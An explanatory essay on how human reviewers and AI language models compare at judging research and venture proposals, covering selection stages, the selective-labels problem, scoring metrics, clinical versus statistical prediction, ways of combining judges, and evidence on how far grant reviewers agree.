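# Human judgement and AI in evaluating innovation proposals

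## What is being judged, and how a judge can be scored

Research funders, investors and companies choose among proposals, which are written plans for something new, such as a research project, venture, product or social programme, submitted to get money or approval. There are usually far more proposals than places. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook on AI for research funders, reports that the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that supports biomedical research, receives more than 600 proposals in a call and funds between 25 and 33. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues) cites a study of the venture capital industry in which firms, which buy stakes in young companies, considered about 101 opportunities for each deal they closed. Funders, investors and companies have to choose years before anyone can tell what a proposal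 was worth, and nobody ever learns what most of the rejected proposals were worth.

Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, now help applicants write proposals, which increases the number to be judged. They can also score, rank or critique proposals. Whether people should stay involved in the judging involves two questions, who judges more accurately and who ought to decide, and answering one does not settle the other. A public funder might owe applicants a human decision even if a machine chose better. It might also give a routine check to a machine that is no better at it than a clerk, because the machine is cheaper.

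### Stages of selection, and who decides at each

Selection usually runs in stages. An eligibility check establishes whether the applicant may apply and has sent the required documents. In triage, the organisation decides which proposals get full review and which to reject early. Specialists then read and score the remaining proposals, a panel compares them with one another, and a board, director or investment partner makes the final decision. Organisations can merge or skip stages. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that backs social entrepreneurs, had over 2,200 applicants for its 2024 challenges. Its staff typically screen out about half of the submissions, outside judges choose finalists from the rest, and the finalists pitch to an expert panel that picks the winners.

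AI can come in at any of these stages, in roughly five arrangements:

1. People alone judge and decide.
2. AI advises. A person sees the model's score or critique and then decides.
3. AI sorts, and people take the doubtful cases.
4. AI decides, and an applicant who objects can appeal to a person.
5. AI alone decides, with no route back to a person.

A human is "in the loop" when they make, confirm or can reverse each decision to which an AI system contributes. Newman-Griffis and colleagues treat this as a spectrum. At one end, experts intervene in what the system does; further along, they only supervise it ("on the loop"); at the other end, they only use its output. An organisation can use several of these arrangements at once, for example by having a machine check eligibility and a panel of professors make the awards.

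Sorting is the hardest of the five to place, because its role depends on what happens to the cases the model classes as clear. At the "la Caixa" foundation, algorithms trained on past proposals and their scores flag proposals that look weak. Two human reviewers then read each flagged proposal quickly, and the foundation rejects it early only if both also judge it weak, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). All other proposals get three detailed expert reviews. A funder that used the same software without the two reviewers would be rejecting proposals automatically.

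Appeals are only a partial safeguard. They can correct a wrong rejection if the applicant has the time and grounds to complain, but they don't correct a wrong award, because applicants who receive funding don't appeal.

### Objective and subjective criteria

Some questions about a proposal have a factual answer, such as whether the applicant is eligible, whether a prototype exists, or whether the budget is attached. Others call for an opinion, such as whether the idea is novel or promising, and two competent people can disagree about them without either being mistaken. Lane and colleagues, who ran an experiment with MIT Solve's screeners, call these objective and subjective criteria.

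The screeners check five criteria in order and stop at the first failure: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible; whether the solution has reached at least the prototype stage; whether it addresses the challenge; whether it relies on technology; and whether it is good enough to merit outside review. In interviews, the screeners described stage, fit with the challenge and use of technology as matters of fact, but completeness and quality as matters of opinion or gut instinct.

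Completeness is, surprisingly, a subjective criterion. A simple rule can find an empty budget field, but MIT Solve's wording ties completeness to whether the text is appropriate and intelligible, which a reader has to judge. Fit with the challenge is also arguably less factual than the screeners suppose. A single criterion often has both objective and subjective parts, so a funder who wants to give "the objective part" to a machine has to rewrite the criteria first.

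Anyone can check a machine's answer to an objective question against the file, but can only compare its answer to a subjective question with another person's opinion or, eventually, with results. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that the existing division of labour, in which staff handle administration and fellow researchers assess content, might still mark the limit of legitimate AI use. There is a little evidence that language models lean towards administrative checks even when asked to review. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting reviews from models on a very small sample of six proposals to the EPSRC, Britain's funder of engineering and physical sciences. Human evaluators found the feedback largely valid, but focused more on checking compliance than on weighing the proposal as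 a whole.

### Why there is no answer key

A biopsy will usually show whether a radiologist was right about a tumour. There is no such test for judgements of innovation proposals, or only one that comes late and is distorted.

It can take years to see how a proposal turns out. The venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and had sold its stake for over $4 billion by 2005, which was a quick and unusually clear success. The effects of research on society often come from several projects together and depend on who uses the results, so they can't be credited to a single grant. Lane and colleagues add that the quality of a creative idea can remain hard to measure even after someone has carried it out.

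Outcomes are also extremely unequal. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) followed American startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while about 6% returned more than five times the investment and produced about half of all gross returns. Many of the firms' final values were estimates, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions. An investor could therefore judge 94 of 100 ventures correctly and still miss about half of the gross returns by rejecting the other six.

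The funding decision also affects the outcome. Funding pays for staff and equipment and adds credibility, and venture firms put increasingly large sums into companies that do well in early tests, so the success of a company they back is partly their own doing. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on decisions that people and algorithms make together, points out that many prediction methods treat outcomes as if they were independent of earlier decisions.

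The hardest problem in scoring a judge is that outcomes exist only for accepted proposals. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. Proposal selection consists entirely of such screening.

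*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains the consequence with small loans. Repayment records can be used to check who was right when a human officer granted a loan that an AI system would have refused, but no such record exists when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have granted. Old data can therefore be used to test an AI that is stricter than the officers, but not one that is more generous. The larger the share of cases that people refused and the AI would have accepted, the more of the AI's decisions cannot be checked.

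In proposal selection, a large share of an AI system's choices may have no observed outcome. Suppose a funder backs 30 proposals out of 600, and an AI system would also have chosen 30, including 12 of the same ones. Six of those 12 succeed. The system's other 18 choices never received funding, so its true score lies between 6 and 24 successes out of 30, and past records cannot narrow that range without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that rejected proposals would have done as well as accepted ones with the same recorded features. That assumption fails if the human judge saw something the algorithm did not, such as a founder's manner in a meeting. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a separate complication and offers partial answers.

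Occasionally a rejected proposal finds another backer and succeeds, showing that the rejection was a mistake. Bessemer, another venture firm, turned down Google and now lists it publicly in an "anti-portfolio" of missed deals. Such cases are instructive, but they come from the rejected ventures that someone else backed.

Selective labels also make human judges hard to assess. One large and successful venture firm gave Kerr and colleagues the scores its partners had assigned to each company at the time of first investment. The correlation between score and eventual return was only 0.1, so the partners could not pick out the best performers within their own portfolio. This does not show that they were unable to tell good ventures from bad, because the figure covers only companies the firm chose to back. If the partners had been skilled at rejecting hopeless ventures, the remaining companies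 would all have been fairly promising, and the scores might have predicted little among them anyway.

### Ways to keep score

Where outcomes are available, researchers use several measures to compare a judge with them, and the measures can disagree badly.

Rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking matches the true one, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 is chance. Spearman's version is 1 - 6S / (n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of proposals and S is the sum of the squared differences between each proposal's positions in the two rankings. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of proposals that the judge puts in the right order, where 50% is chance. Value capture is the value of the judge's top picks divided by the value of the best possible picks.

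Suppose five proposals, A to E, turn out to be worth 200, 10, 3, 2 and 1. Judge X ranks them B, A, C, D, E, and Judge Y ranks them A, E, D, C, B.

| Measure | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Value capture with one place | 5% | 100% |
| Value capture with two places | 100% | 96% |

Judge X swaps A and B but ranks the rest correctly. The squared gaps add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 - 12/120 = 0.9. Judge Y ranks A correctly but reverses the rest. The squared gaps add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 - 120/120 = 0. If there is money for only one proposal, X picks one worth 10 and Y picks the one worth 200. Despite a nearly perfect ranking, X does worse than a random choice, which would capture about 22% of the best proposal's value on average, compared with X's 5%. If two proposals can be funded, the judges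 do almost equally well. Which judge is more accurate depends on how many proposals can be funded and which mistakes do the most harm.

This happens with real judges. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people rank 30 technology campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much each would raise, while the campaigns were still running. The best of three investors with business-school training reached a rank correlation of 0.45. A ranking pooled from the paired comparisons of 346 managers reached 0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. But the managers' top five captured 85% of the best possible value, compared with 50% for the investor's top five and an average of 19% for random picks.

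The amounts raised ranged from $10 to $481,926, and two campaigns, for a control ring for keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, took more than two thirds of all the money. Any list with both in its top five was certain to score at least 78% on value capture. The managers' strong result therefore depends heavily on two good picks, and they might not have done as well with a different set of 30 campaigns. Value capture is the measure closest to what an investor cares about, but when outcomes are skewed it is also the one that luck can affect most.

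Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent judges' scores for the same proposals match. It is popular because it is easy to measure and doesn't require knowing the proposals' outcomes. Agreement tends to be low, and *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers across 4,000 social science proposals. Low agreement limits accuracy. If reviewers are equally good and their personal quirks are unrelated to the outcome, a correlation of 0.2 between them limits each reviewer's correlation with the outcome to the square root of 0.2, about 0.45. Averaging three reviewers' scores raises this limit to about 0.65.

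High agreement does not guarantee that judges are right. Two judges who both ranked the five proposals B, A, C, D, E would agree perfectly, and both would pass over A. Similarly, Csaszar and colleagues point out that a model may match expert opinion because it shares the experts' biases.

Rejecting a good proposal at triage is worse than passing a weak one, because the good proposal is lost, while the weak one only takes up some reviewers' time. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for scoring screening systems by recall, the share of the proposals worth keeping that a system keeps. They tested a language model and a hand-built keyword filter on 959 proposals to an Indian national programme, of which a committee had passed 323. The model matched the committee on 72% of proposals, compared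 with the 66% that would have matched if every proposal had been rejected. The model's recall was 46%, against 79% for the keyword filter. It rejected 175 of the committee's choices, while the filter rejected 68.

High recall alone is easy to achieve, because a system that passes every proposal scores 100% but saves no work. The filter did pass more proposals than the model, 370 to 244. The model passed fewer partly because it ran under extra rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases. Both were scored against the committee's verdict, and it is unknown how many of those 175 proposals would have succeeded.

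## Theories of when judgement beats a formula, and when to combine them

### The case for formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. A statistical model is a fixed rule or trained algorithm that turns listed features of a case into a prediction. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success at university, relapse and violence. The models did better in almost every study, even though they had only part of the information the clinicians had, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

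In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review of 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in about half the studies (63), people did better in 8, and the other 65 found no difference. A tie still favours the formula, because it costs almost nothing to apply to the next case.

A formula can beat judgement without being a very good one. A proper linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the weights that best fit past outcomes. An improper one gets its weights some other way, for instance by counting every feature equally. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, presented evidence that even improper models predict better than clinical intuition. One such model predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex.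 Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, reports that 28 of 30 happy couples in one small study had sex more often than they argued. Dawes did not think this was profound, but used it to show that such a crude rule could predict something so important.

Crude rules do well partly because they use an expert's knowledge of which features matter and whether each should raise or lower the score. They also apply that knowledge the same way every time, which people don't. This inconsistency is a form of noise, meaning unwanted scatter between judgements of the same thing, as distinct from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much noise harms accuracy. He had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 scales of a personality test, then fitted a linear model to each clinician's answers. Each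 model captured only how that clinician tended to weigh the scales, yet on new cases it was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

A model of a reviewer can predict outcomes better than the reviewer because it removes random inconsistency. Suppose a reviewer's usual way of weighing proposals would correlate 0.5 with outcomes if applied with perfect consistency, but the reviewer's scores correlate only 0.5 with each other when the same proposals are scored twice. If the scatter is random, the reviewer's actual accuracy is 0.5 times the square root of 0.5, or about 0.35. A model of the reviewer restores it to 0.5 without any new information about the proposals. The model also copies the reviewer's biases exactly, so a funder that automated its panel this way would apply the same biases more consistently.

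### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied experts who perform well under pressure. They expected to disagree about intuition but agreed on most of the important points. Intuition here means a quick judgement, based on recognition, that the person making it cannot fully explain.

Klein's best cases were fire commanders and nurses. The commanders usually thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and used it if it seemed to work. Nurses in intensive care for newborns could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked the nurses about particular incidents and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

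Kahneman and Klein concluded that skill of this kind needs two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a judge can observe and what happens next.
2. The judge has had long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

The judge's confidence is not on the list. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt able to foresee how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, whether or not it is reliable. This is a particular hazard for proposal reviewers, because applicants work hard to make their proposals coherent.

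Early-stage proposals do badly on the second condition. An investor who backs three ventures a year for ten years will have 30 outcomes to learn from, most of them known only years after the decision. If about 6% of ventures return more than five times the investment, as in the American data that Kerr and colleagues analysed, only about two of those outcomes will be big successes. Chess masters, by comparison, learn to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Academic reviewers can have even less to learn from, because they may score proposals for years without hearing what became of any of them.

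The feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease to them. Funders risk a benign version of this, because their backing helps the applicants they believe in to succeed, and that success makes the funders more confident in their ability to spot talent.

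It is less clear whether proposals meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein judged that stock-picking and long-range political forecasting have close to zero validity, so nobody can acquire skill at them. Stock prices are hard to predict because they already reflect any useful public information. Grant applications are not priced by a market in this way, so predictable differences between them could survive. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best language model's ranking of campaigns correlated 0.74 with the money they raised, which is direct evidence of regularity in one setting. Those results arrived within weeks, though, and predicting the effects of a research grant over 15 years may be much closer to political forecasting.

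Kahneman and Klein consider it normal for professionals to be skilled at some parts of their job and not others, and this is probably true of reviewers. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at detecting fraud. A chemist who has run hundreds of reactions has had quick, clear feedback on whether a method is likely to work, but very little on whether a working method will change an industry. If so, funders should trust reviewers' intuition about feasibility more than their intuition about impact, even though reviewers often score both on the same scale.

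When the cues are weak, Kahneman and Klein expect an algorithm to outperform people, though still to be wrong often, because it can detect faint regularities and use them consistently. But they say that building one requires a good list of variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that won't soon change. Personal loans meet these requirements, and algorithms have largely replaced loan officers' judgement there. Innovation proposals meet few of them. There is rarely an agreed measure of success, and the most innovative proposals may have few close precedents. These gaps make it hard to train a formula, and they also keep people from acquiring skill.

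### Simple rules when data are scarce

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that a simple rule can predict better than a sophisticated model when there are few past cases to learn from. A flexible model fits chance patterns in its sample along with the real one, and the chance patterns don't recur in new cases. A simple rule avoids this problem because it ignores most of the data.

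Suppose five unrelated features of a proposal, all measured on a common scale, predict its outcome with true weights of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. Predictions using these weights would have a correlation of 0.47 with outcomes. Simply adding up the five features would give a correlation of 0.45, even though the first feature matters three times as much as the last. In practice, a funder doesn't know the weights and has to estimate them from past awards. If the features and errors are normally distributed, the funder needs about 130 past cases before the estimated weights can be expected to predict the outcomes of new proposals with less squared error than equal weights. A foundation that makes 30 awards a year would need more than four years of awards, and would then have to wait for the results.

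Kahneman took a similar view of Dawes's work. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes him as writing that equal weights are likely to predict new cases as accurately as the weights that were optimal in the original sample, and that later research favoured equal weights even more strongly.

Equal weights do badly if one feature matters far more than the others, or if somebody has misjudged whether a feature predicts success or failure. Scarce data are a reason against using an elaborate model trained on a funder's own small archive. They don't justify relying on gut feeling, because a rule such as "count how many of these five things the applicant has" is explicit, and anyone can apply it and check it.

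Language models partly get around the shortage. Because they have already learned from an enormous body of text, a funder can ask one for a score without supplying a list of features or any past awards. The funder still needs outcomes to find out whether the score is any good.

### Can a machine judge what is new?

Some strategy scholars object that all of this treats judgement as prediction from past cases, and that the past is a poor guide to anything really new. Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger argue that businesses create value by developing their own theories of how to bring about something that doesn't yet exist. On this view, more data won't produce the theory, because the theory determines which data are worth collecting.

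Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, apply the argument to AI with the example of powered flight. In the late 19th century the evidence was against it. The scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine for people was impossible. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, agreed. In 1903, the year the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wrights believed in flight anyway. They studied why earlier machines had failed, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to take measurements that nobody had. Felin and Holweg call a belief that existing evidence doesn't yet support a "data-belief asymmetry". They argue that AI cannot form one, because it fits its beliefs to existing data.

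*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) bases a similar argument on how language models work. They learn to predict the next piece of text, so they are most likely to produce what appears most often in their training text. McBride argues that a model trained on everything written up to 2006 and asked for an innovative phone would have come up with a better BlackBerry. Apple's first iPhone had no keyboard, a sealed battery, a glass screen, a slower network connection than its rivals and an operating system taken from a desktop computer, and each of these choices went against industry opinion.

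Two other objections often accompany this one. The first concerns Knightian uncertainty, when the possible outcomes or their probabilities are unknown. If nobody can list what might happen, a model has no frequencies to learn from. The second concerns tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down, such as a sense of how a founder treats colleagues or what insiders think of a laboratory. A model trained on text lacks this knowledge unless someone describes it.

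McBride claims that language models with their current architecture will never make scientific breakthroughs, but this is wrong at least for mathematics, where AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in autumn 2026. The narrower claim about strategy is still open, because there is no way to check a business strategy comparable to a computer's check of a proof.

These arguments are mostly about inventing, which is their main weakness as a guide to selecting proposals. The Wright brothers correspond to the applicants, and the reviewers would have been eminent scientists in relevant fields, such as LeConte and Kelvin, who would have turned the proposal down. The example is good evidence that people can have ideas that go beyond the data, but it gives no reason to think that a panel will recognise such ideas. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which the unlikely belief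 turned out to be right. They also admit that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or merely early, and a funder needs its reviewers to make that distinction.

Judging an idea may also be easier than inventing one. Kahneman and Klein describe a test in which people look for one word that goes with three others. Few people can quickly find the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. Similarly, a proposal already sets out its theory, so the judge only has to check whether the steps hold. But the merit of a radical proposal, unlike the answer to a word puzzle, usually isn't obvious on sight. For example, Steve Ballmer laughed at the iPhone when he was head of Microsoft.

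Knightian uncertainty is just as much of a problem for people. If a situation has no stable regularities, it fails Kahneman and Klein's first condition, and an expert's intuition about it deserves no special trust. A reviewer can still reason explicitly about causes, for example by arguing that a battery will overheat because of its geometry. But such reasoning can be written down and checked, and how well a model can do it is an open question.

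How a judge reasons may not matter much. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, distinguishes how much reasoning a task seems to require from how well a system demonstrably performs it. Speech recognition and game-playing programs often improved by optimising a score, without imitating human thought. The essay predicts that organisations will hand decisions to AI first where they can score the results, limit the damage from errors, state what they want and hold someone accountable. An early sift with a second look at rejections comes closer to meeting these conditions than a final decision on a ten-year programme.

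Two of the objections still apply to judging. First, a model that marks down ideas for being unlike its training data would do fine on ordinary proposals but miss the rare exceptions that produce most of the returns. McBride cites research in which machine-learning algorithms matched or outperformed angel investors on average but missed the extreme winners. Second, tacit knowledge matters whenever the reviewer has met the applicant and the model has only the file.

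The Kickstarter tournament supports the reply but doesn't settle the matter. The best model ranked the campaigns far more accurately than the best investor, but Csaszar and colleagues accept that standard summaries, quick results and a crowd of buyers may suit pattern-matching unusually well. A better test would have people rate a large set of proposals for novelty before anyone knows the outcomes. Models and experts would then predict the results, and researchers would compare their accuracy at each level of novelty. The models' advantage should shrink or reverse among the most novel proposals if McBride is right, especially in picking the few best, but should persist if judging needs less than inventing. Letting some experts interview the applicants would show what tacit knowledge adds. Ideally, a funder would also award some grants by lottery, so that researchers could see the outcomes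 of proposals that both the models and the experts would have rejected.

The test would not work on old cases with today's models, because their training data includes the outcomes, such as the iPhone's success. In principle, researchers could train a model only on text from before some date and have it rank the proposals of the following decade.

### When a second judge helps

An organisation can average a person's scores with a model's instead of choosing between them. Whether it should do so depends on three correlations. Suppose the two judges' scores and the outcomes are each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r1 be the correlation of the first judge's scores with the outcomes, r2 that of the second judge's scores with the outcomes, and r12 the correlation between the two judges' scores.

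The sum of the two scores has a covariance of r1 + r2 with the outcomes. Its variance is 1 + 1 + 2r12. A correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviations, and halving the sum to get an average doesn't change it, so:

accuracy of the equal average = (r1 + r2) / √(2 + 2r12)

If two judges are equally accurate, the average of their judgements is always more accurate than either judge alone, unless they agree perfectly. This is the reason to average the judgements of a panel of similarly accurate reviewers. When one judge is much more accurate than the other, the average can be less accurate than the better judge alone.

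The table shows an example using the best model (accuracy 0.74) and the best investor (0.45) in the Kickstarter tournament, at three levels of agreement between them. The last two columns use the weights that would maximize accuracy.

| Correlation between judges | Equal average | Best weights | Weaker judge's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 22% |
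| 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 4% |

An equal average of the experts' and the model's scores beats the model alone only if the two sets of scores correlate below about 0.29. When Csaszar and colleagues averaged them, the result was 0.67, compared with 0.74 for the model alone. Correlations between their experts and the top models ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.58, and a correlation at the top of that range would explain why the average did worse.

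The investor may still have something to contribute. If the first judge has a weight of 1 and the investor has a small weight w, their combined accuracy is (r1 + w × r2) / √(1 + 2w × r12 + w²). For very small w, this is higher than r1 only if r2 is greater than r1 × r12. That product is the accuracy the investor would have just by resembling the first judge, with no separate knowledge of the outcome. If the correlation between the judges is 0.4, it is about 0.30. The investor's accuracy of 0.45 is well above that, so the investor should get some weight, though much less than half. If the correlation is 0.61 or more, the investor should get none.

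A person can therefore improve the predictions of a more accurate model, but only by using information that the model lacks. A reviewer who reads the same summary as the model and reaches similar conclusions slightly less reliably adds noise, while an even less accurate reviewer who has visited the laboratory may add useful information. Meehl accepted that, in an extreme case, if a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But people can't reliably tell their good hunches from their bad ones, so a reviewer who is free to overrule the model is likely to think they have such decisive information more often than they do.

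Choosing the weights is harder than it looks in the table. The best weights depend on how accurate each judge is, and an organisation rarely has enough outcomes to estimate that well. With 30 outcomes, a measured accuracy of 0.45 has a 90% interval of about 0.17 to 0.66. The investor was also picked as the best of three after the outcomes were known, which tends to overstate accuracy. Weights estimated from so few cases have the problem Gigerenzer described. Equal weights are a sensible default, but a poor choice when there is strong evidence that one judge is better.

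The formula is exact for ordinary correlations between standardised scores but only approximate for the tournament's rank correlations, because turning averaged scores back into a ranking changes the distances between proposals. The formula also measures accuracy across the whole list, not just among the top picks. Averaging favours proposals that everybody quite likes. If one judge scores a proposal 3 standard deviations above the mean and the other scores it 1 below, its average of 1 puts it behind a proposal that both judges score at 1.2. If most of the value lies in a few proposals that only one judge can recognise, a funder might do better to let each judge choose some of the winners alone.

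A reviewer who sees the model's score before forming an opinion will probably end up closer to it, which raises r12. This makes the combination worse unless the reviewer also becomes more accurate. An organisation that intends to average the two scores should therefore collect the reviewer's score before showing them the model's.

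## How well human reviewers pick novel proposals

### How far reviewers agree

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, usually has about three scientists score each application for its standard project grant, the R01. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published a re-creation of this process, in which 43 reviewers rated 25 real applications. They estimated agreement between reviewers at 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 means that scores vary only because the proposals do. Pier told the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), that each reviewer consistently turned a list of weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed in how they did this.

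All 25 applications had won funding, though, either at once or after a revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why this matters. Agreement is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

agreement = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance within proposals)

Suppose the variance between proposals is 1 and the variance among reviewers of the same proposal is 2. Agreement is then 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. If a researcher keeps only the good proposals and the variance between them falls to 0.25, agreement drops to 0.25/(0.25 + 2), or 0.11, even though the reviewers are as noisy as before.

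In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and colleagues found agreement of 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best-rated two thirds, estimated agreement fell to zero. That drop is somewhat exaggerated because they picked the best proposals using the same scores whose agreement they were measuring, which automatically reduces the spread of scores.

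Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner test in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* They had 412 scientists review 48 R01 proposals, half of them funded at the first attempt and half funded only after being rejected and revised. Each proposal got about 26 reviews, far more than usual. Three reviewers together reached a reliability of only 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. This suggests that NIH reviewers agree only slightly about reasonably good applications.

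Other funders do somewhat better. The table combines older results collected by Erosheva and colleagues with results from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders.

| Funder | Proposals | Which proposals | One reviewer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (Pier) | 25 | Funded | 0 | 0 |
| NIH (Forscher) | 48 | Eventually funded | about 0.08 | 0.2 |
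| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | Top 78% | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | All with comparable reviews | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | All | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | All | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 |
| NIH (Erosheva) | 2,076 | All | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Each proposal's average score combines about three to five reviews. A common threshold for good reliability is 0.75, and none of these funders reaches it.

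The European Union's Marie Curie fellowships are an apparent exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reports very high agreement between reviewers, but it used a different measure, the number of points between reviewers' scores and their average. If reviewers give every proposal a high mark, their scores will be close together without distinguishing good proposals from bad. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores of the four and also the lowest reliability.

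Little of the disagreement between reviewers comes from some being harsher than others. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing every reviewer's general strictness would reduce it by only about 1.5%, so funders would gain little by adjusting scores for strictness. Most of the disagreement comes from how individual reviewers judge particular proposals. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did, perhaps because they notice more things to argue about, or because funders send them the hardest cases.

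Reviewers agree least about significance and innovation, the qualities that matter most for novel work. In the study by Forscher and colleagues, three reviewers reached a reliability of about 0.3 when rating the investigator, but a funder would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5 on a project's significance. Ratings of innovation were also particularly unreliable. Reviewers can judge an investigator by counting papers and past grants, which makes their ratings reliable but doesn't help much in judging whether the new idea is good.

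Reviewers also agree more about what to reject than about what to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) applied a hypothetical funding threshold to pairs of reviewers. Pairs agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the best. Some of this gap arises because the unfundable scores covered about three quarters of the scale. The result still suggests that human panels are more reliable at screening out weak proposals than at choosing between strong ones.

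### Whether scores predict results

Agreement matters less than whether reviewers' scores predict how proposals turn out. The largest test is a 2015 study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who followed 137,215 R01 grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared each grant's percentile score, where 0 is best, with the papers, citations and patents that came from it.

Better scores predicted better results, even after Li and Agha adjusted for the field, the year, and the applicant's publications, previous grants and institution. A score about 10 points worse predicted 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. Reviewers therefore seem to learn something from proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

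A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more negative conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

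The range of scores explains part of the disagreement. Li and Agha included about 34,000 grants that scored worse than 20. Dropping them cuts the standard deviation of the scores from about 10 points to under 6, which leaves less variation with which to predict outcomes. The venture partners' scores have the same limitation because they cover only companies the partners had already chosen to back. But a funder with little money has to rank strong proposals.

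The rest is mostly a difference in how the two teams describe their results. In the narrower group, Fang and colleagues found that each extra point of score was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. Ten points would mean about 96 fewer, a large drop given that the average grant in the full data had 291. Scores explain so little of the variation because grants with the same score differ enormously in how often they are cited. A score is therefore a poor guide to how a single grant will do, but choosing thousands of grants by score could still produce noticeably more citations than choosing at random.

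The figure of 96 is probably too high. Fang and colleagues did not adjust it for the year of the award, and newer grants tended to have better scores and also more citations, since researchers now cite more papers. But both studies found that scores were most informative at the very top. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better had significantly more citations than the rest, while neighbouring scores worse than 2 were hard to tell apart.

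Because of selective labels, neither study provides evidence about the proposals that the NIH rejected. Citations are also an imperfect measure of a medical grant's success, since its purpose is to improve health.

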